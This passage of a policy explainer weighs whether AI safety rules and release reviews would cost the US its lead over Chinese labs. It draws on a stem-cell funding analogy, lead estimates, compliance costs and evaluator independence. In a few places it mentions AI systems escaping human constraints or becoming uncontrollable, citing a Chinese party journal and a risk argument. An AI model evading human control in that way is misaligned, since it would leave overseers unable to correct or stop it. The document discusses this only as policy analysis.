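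If the public frontier was eight months ahead of DeepSeek in April, the frontier inside the labs may have been closer to a year ahead. A regulator who watched only released models would have been about four months behind, which is a long time at the present pace. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for "greater visibility into internal deployments", together with mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate. A government would need the same information to know whether a release rule slows development or only keeps new models inside the labs.

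### What happened when the US limited money for stem-cell research?

AI controls are too recent for anyone to have followed their effects for long, but US limits on funding for stem cell research have a longer record. In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. The limits did not apply to funding from private donors, companies or states.

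In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured what followed by counting the later papers by American and foreign scientists that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that researchers had also discovered in the late 1990s and that the policy did not affect. This comparison shows how the American share of citing papers might have changed without the policy.

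By this measure, American research on the cells was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Over those seven years, American scientists produced roughly four years' worth of the expected work. Their yearly output recovered, but there is no sign in the study that they made up the missing work.

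Researchers at the 25 leading American universities were nearly back to normal after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Rich institutions could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006, and kept the work in separate laboratories so that no federal money would support it. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limits had increased total funding by drawing in states, industry and charities. However, state money cannot explain the start of the rebound, because New Jersey, the first state to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005.

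Some work also moved into international partnerships. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell in 2001, but the drop did not last, whereas papers by Americans alone fell much further. A shift abroad would exaggerate the measured decline, as in the studies of GDPR. But foreign stem-cell research did not grow measurably faster than foreign research on RNA interference, so work moving abroad probably explains only part of the decline.

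Furman and colleagues caution that uncertainty may have caused some of the American decline. Scientists did not know in early 2001 what the new president would allow, and the decline began before he announced his policy. The estimates also depend on what the decline is measured against. It is clear only in 2002 and 2003 when the comparison is with research on other kinds of stem cells, although that is a poor comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two fields.

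Chinese AI developers have responded to chip controls much as stem-cell scientists responded to losing support for new cell lines. Those scientists found other money or foreign partners, and labs that could not import Blackwell chips rented or smuggled them. In both cases some groups adapted sooner than others. DeepSeek and Moonshot were training on Blackwell chips while several large competitors apparently were not. Money alone can't explain this, since Alibaba and Tencent are far richer than Moonshot.

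The comparison is much weaker for American frontier labs. They do not depend on federal grants, so a limit on public funding would hardly affect them, while a limit on chips or training would restrict them more than Bush's policy restricted Harvard. Furman and colleagues could also count biologists' work because it was published, but an AI lab that stopped publishing would disappear from such a count without having slowed down. The comparison may be most useful for its timing. Even with private money allowed and foreign partners available, the best-funded American universities needed about two years to work around a partial restriction. A delay of that length would matter far more in AI, where Gan's racing labs complete their takeoff in 18 months.

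## Would rules at home hand the lead to China or to the largest companies?

American law can slow OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has much less power over the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials in Washington therefore warn that regulatory friction at home would make the United States lose its lead. Smaller companies worry instead that rules would strengthen the largest labs, which can most easily afford to comply. Either objection could be right even if the race is dangerous.

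Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

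Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned in an August manifesto that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) has the full passage). According to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*, he reasoned that even a small lead is valuable because AI companies copy each other's breakthroughs within months.

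### How far ahead are the American labs?

On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 fits within that range.

Some estimates of the US lead over China fell sharply in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

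That figure looks too low. Front-end coding is one skill among many, and K3 did much worse at hacking, the ability that worries governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged it at least four months behind overall and probably about six, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. By late November the gap seemed more likely to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it could reach nine months as Chinese labs struggled with export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

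Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate for released models. The labs' internal models may be further apart.

### What would a delay do to the lead?

If Chinese labs keep up their present pace, a rule that delays American labs shortens their lead by the length of the delay. A 30-day review of every new model shortens the lead by one month in total, not one month per release, because each model arrives one month later than it would have without the review.

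Some rules cost labs money instead of time, so that cost has to be converted into time to compare it with America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, or one to two years. It estimates that laws like California's and New York's add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 per cent. An American lab could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, a 2 per cent cost would shorten the lead by three to six days.

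The table shows the months of lead that would remain after four kinds of rule. A negative number means that China would be ahead.

| Rule | Delay | If the lead is two weeks | If it is four months | If it is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules adding 2 per cent to training costs | Up to 6 days | 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 30-day review of each model | 1 month | −0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 90-day review, as in Trump's withdrawn draft order | 3 months | −2.5 | 1 | 4 |
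| Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit, applied only in the US | 12 months | −11.5 | −8 | −5 |

A month's delay would therefore give China the lead only if the lowest estimate is right, while a year's delay would do so on any of these estimates. A permanently slower pace would also eventually erase any lead. If American labs advanced at 80 per cent of the Chinese labs' speed, a seven-month lead would last 35 months, and at half their speed it would last 14.

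The loss is probably smaller than the table shows, for two reasons. During a release review, a lab can keep using its new model for research, so its real lead need not shrink. Chinese labs also depend partly on American progress. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already proved, and train on similar data at lower cost. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

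When American labs release their models later, Chinese labs have to wait longer to learn from them. If half of any American delay passes on to China this way, a 30-day review shortens the American lead by about two weeks, and if all of it does, the lead stays the same. Zuckerberg's premise that companies quickly copy each other supports this reply to him.

A slowdown in development is riskier, because Chinese labs could use the time to absorb what they have already seen. But as they approached the frontier, they would have less to copy and would have to make their own discoveries, with what 80,000 Hours estimates is roughly a sixteenth of America's computing power. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated research. This is more plausible for a slowdown of a few months than for one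 of several years, which would give China time to build more of its own chips.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten have objected to the 1 per cent estimates too. One pointed out that tracking the location of chips, a likely next demand, would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another noted that a fixed cap on training computation would cost more each year, as labs bought chips that they could not fully use. The blog accepts that ten rules costing 10 per cent each might tip a close race. If together they doubled the cost of training, the same conversion would give a loss of about four to seven months, which could be the whole lead. Its argument therefore supports disclosure and testing but not strict pacing.

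Some safety rules could even lengthen America's lead. California's law makes labs describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Rules on the use of AI may do more harm. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is likely to compete mainly by putting slightly weaker models to work in factories, schools and drones. A law like Colorado's, which requires yearly assessments from organisations that use AI to make decisions, could discourage American hospitals and small businesses from adopting it.

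### What if foreign models have to obey the same rules?

A rule can treat American and Chinese developers alike by covering every model sold in the United States. If only American models face a 30-day review, their seven-month lead over Chinese models shrinks to six months there. If Chinese models face the same review, the lead stays at seven months in the United States but shrinks to six elsewhere.

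This protects American labs' sales at home, and therefore the money they have to buy chips. It does little for national security, because an American sales rule cannot delay what Moonshot builds or what the Chinese state uses.

Open-weight models are also hard to regulate. Regulators could bar American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, which would affect most businesses, but anyone with enough chips could still download and run it. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a rule exempted open-weight models, the public could get untested models only slightly weaker than the tested ones.

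Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg opposes restricting access to foreign open models and would rather remove the hurdles facing American ones. Meta publishes open-weight models, so it would benefit from fewer hurdles. Holding Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot to the same test would address a complaint about unequal treatment, but it would not speed up either company's releases.

### Is a short lead worth the risk?

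Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, questions whether speed would deliver the security that governments want from it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea of giving up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes strategic sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Moving faster produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
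3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

Abiri counters the worry about China by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such a fall can exaggerate how much China has caught up, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. American systems have led since at least 2023, but any particular ability remains exclusive to them for only about seven months. This supports Abiri's point that a country cannot keep a dangerous capability to itself by inventing it first.

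The case against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. But investors seem to have responded to GDPR by funding fewer young European companies. The effect of regulation on innovation depends a great deal on the specific rule.

The third assumption matters most. An American lab that hurries may help terrorists make a biological weapon, or may build a system that nobody can control, and the country would not be protected from either just because the lab is American. If the United States and China each remove their safeguards because the other might, both end up in more danger. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

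Zuckerberg and Abiri both believe that rivals catch up within months. Zuckerberg thinks this makes a small lead precious because it is easy to lose, while Abiri thinks such a brief lead is not worth much danger. Recursive self-improvement could prove Zuckerberg right, since a lab might turn a few months' lead into a permanent one. But Amodei and many others think hurrying is most dangerous at that stage.

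How much risk is worth taking to keep a lead also depends on how bad losing it would be. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, e is the harm from a rival's success as a fraction of the harm from a disaster. If a delay lowers the chance of disaster by c and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by q, it is worthwhile roughly when c is greater than e × q.

If a delay makes a Chinese lead 10 percentage points more likely, someone who considers such a lead a fifth as bad as a catastrophe should accept the delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 points. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter suggests that he considers a Chinese lead about as bad as a catastrophe, in which case the cut would have to be more than about 10 points. Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit cuts the risk by 28 points, but only if every lab in the race obeys it, because a Chinese lab that kept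 racing could cause the catastrophe itself.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the worry about China is partly psychological, because American officials take China's strength in other areas, such as its ambitious plans, as a sign that it is about to catch up in frontier AI. If the desired lead is always a little larger than the present one, the China objection can block a slowdown however far behind Chinese labs fall.

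### Can the US slow down and hold China back?

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China while giving up some of it for safety. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked the government to stop selling advanced chips to China, act against smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also argued that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

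The estimates support the pairing. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress projection that allowing the direct chip sales then under discussion would cut America's advantage in new computing power from at least 10:1 to about 2:1. By the conversion used above, that would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, compared with a few days for the blog's safety rules. Because of smuggling, chip controls have slowed Chinese developers much less than they could, so better enforcement might offset the delay from a fairly long safety review.

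The pairing also makes agreement with China harder. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These comments appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and served Beijing's interests. Still, Xiang identified a real difficulty, because a government has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it in second place.

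Amodei considers an agreement to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He expects agreement on common testing before release to be more difficult, and a limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. China could accept a ban on AI-made biological weapons without weakening its competitive position, which is probably why he ranks that kind of agreement as the most feasible.

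Chinese authorities have also begun to describe the danger in stronger terms. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

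Neither statement commits a Chinese lab to slow down. In the summer, Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* described Chinese policy as calling for "secure and controllable" AI while putting rapid development first in practice. But if the new law delays Chinese models, American rules will reduce the American lead by less, since the lead changes only by the difference between the two countries' delays. A 30-day review in both countries would leave the gap unchanged. Bessent predicts that China will not pause. Its government has rejected one plan from an American executive, but Washington has not tested that prediction by offering a mutual limit.

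### Do compliance costs protect the largest labs?

Fixed costs fall more heavily on small companies, which have less revenue to cover them. An audit, for example, may cost a small developer nearly as much as it costs a large one, whereas a requirement to use a set share of computing power for safety takes the same proportion from both.

At its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earns about $44 billion a year. Cohere, a Canadian developer that mainly serves businesses, raised $500 million in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The table compares three possible yearly costs with these two sums. The first two costs come from Astral Codex Ten. The third and largest is $200 million, one-fifth of the $1 billion that Anthropic is paying Accenture over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

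| Yearly cost | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of Cohere's 2025 funding round |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, METR's estimated budget | 0.01% | 1% |
| $25 million, a guess at what a large lab would spend on its own danger tests | 0.06% | 5% |
| $200 million, Anthropic's contract with Accenture | 0.5% | 40% |

The comparison is rough, because Cohere also has customers and may need its funding to last for several years. But by this measure, $25 million a year is nearly 90 times as heavy a burden for the smaller company. The American Conservative argues that such costs would strangle new companies before they could challenge Anthropic.

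Audits are a minor obstacle for frontier developers. Astral Codex Ten guesses that training a model like GPT-6 costs $25 billion to $75 billion, at least a thousand times the $25 million for testing. A company that can afford the training can easily afford the tests. Compliance costs are more likely to hurt developers of smaller models, who aren't competing at the frontier.

A threshold can exempt those developers. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Captain Compliance reported that Washington's review framework would probably leave out all but the most advanced systems. But if a $25 million audit became compulsory at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew just past that line would suddenly owe 5 per cent of its revenue. It might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger lab. Charging developers in proportion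 to their revenue, and paying auditors from the proceeds, would avoid this jump in cost.

Exemptions also leave gaps in safety, because a small developer can build a dangerous model, especially by adapting an open-weight one. A rule based on what a model can do would cover more of the dangerous models, but some small companies would have to pay for tests to find out whether the rule applied to them. Governments could offer the first tests free.

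If rules did push a competitor out, the race might slow. Gan's model gives a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe with two racing labs and 75 per cent with three. But fewer labs would also mean higher prices and more concentrated power. Zuckerberg told Axios that such centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. A government that tried to make AI safer by reducing the number of labs would have to decide which companies to trust with that power.

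### Who should write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, is more concerned with who designs an audit than with its price. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the leading labs' plan to set common standards and limit progress a "cartel".

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing how another firm could qualify. The agencies took their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Another example is a 1985 European exemption from competition law for car manufacturers. The manufacturers had argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced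 cars because cars were so complex and safety-critical.

The rating agencies are a warning about both closed lists of approved evaluators and evaluators paid by the companies they examine. Anthropic's contract with Accenture has the second weakness. But the example supports better oversight, such as published criteria and independent funding. Gomez himself does not reject government rules. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. He also has a commercial reason to resist standards written by his larger competitors.

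Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The largest labs have a mixed record of lobbying on safety rules, though they would presumably lobby for more if they saw every rule as protection from competition. Anthropic has asked for mandatory tests, while New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states, Axios reported. Lobbying against some rules does not disprove Gomez's charge, because a lab can oppose a costly audit and still welcome an antitrust waiver that lets it agree on standards with its main rivals.

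The political communication scholar Dave Karpf distrusts the labs as much as Gomez does, and concludes that they need more government friction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, and that a commercial race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Bank supervisors have influence, he argues, because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who is there only at a company's invitation has no legal right to enter and no fines to back up their findings.

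Karpf also expects pay to undermine the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He thinks an evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at the company. One who earned as much as Anthropic's staff would probably depend on the same funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

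Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already asked governments to require other labs to admit evaluators. Karpf's point about power still applies to everything the labs have done so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI can each withdraw their evaluators' access. Legislation could remove that choice, but governments rarely match the labs' salaries, so a law would also need to fund competitive pay for inspectors and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected.
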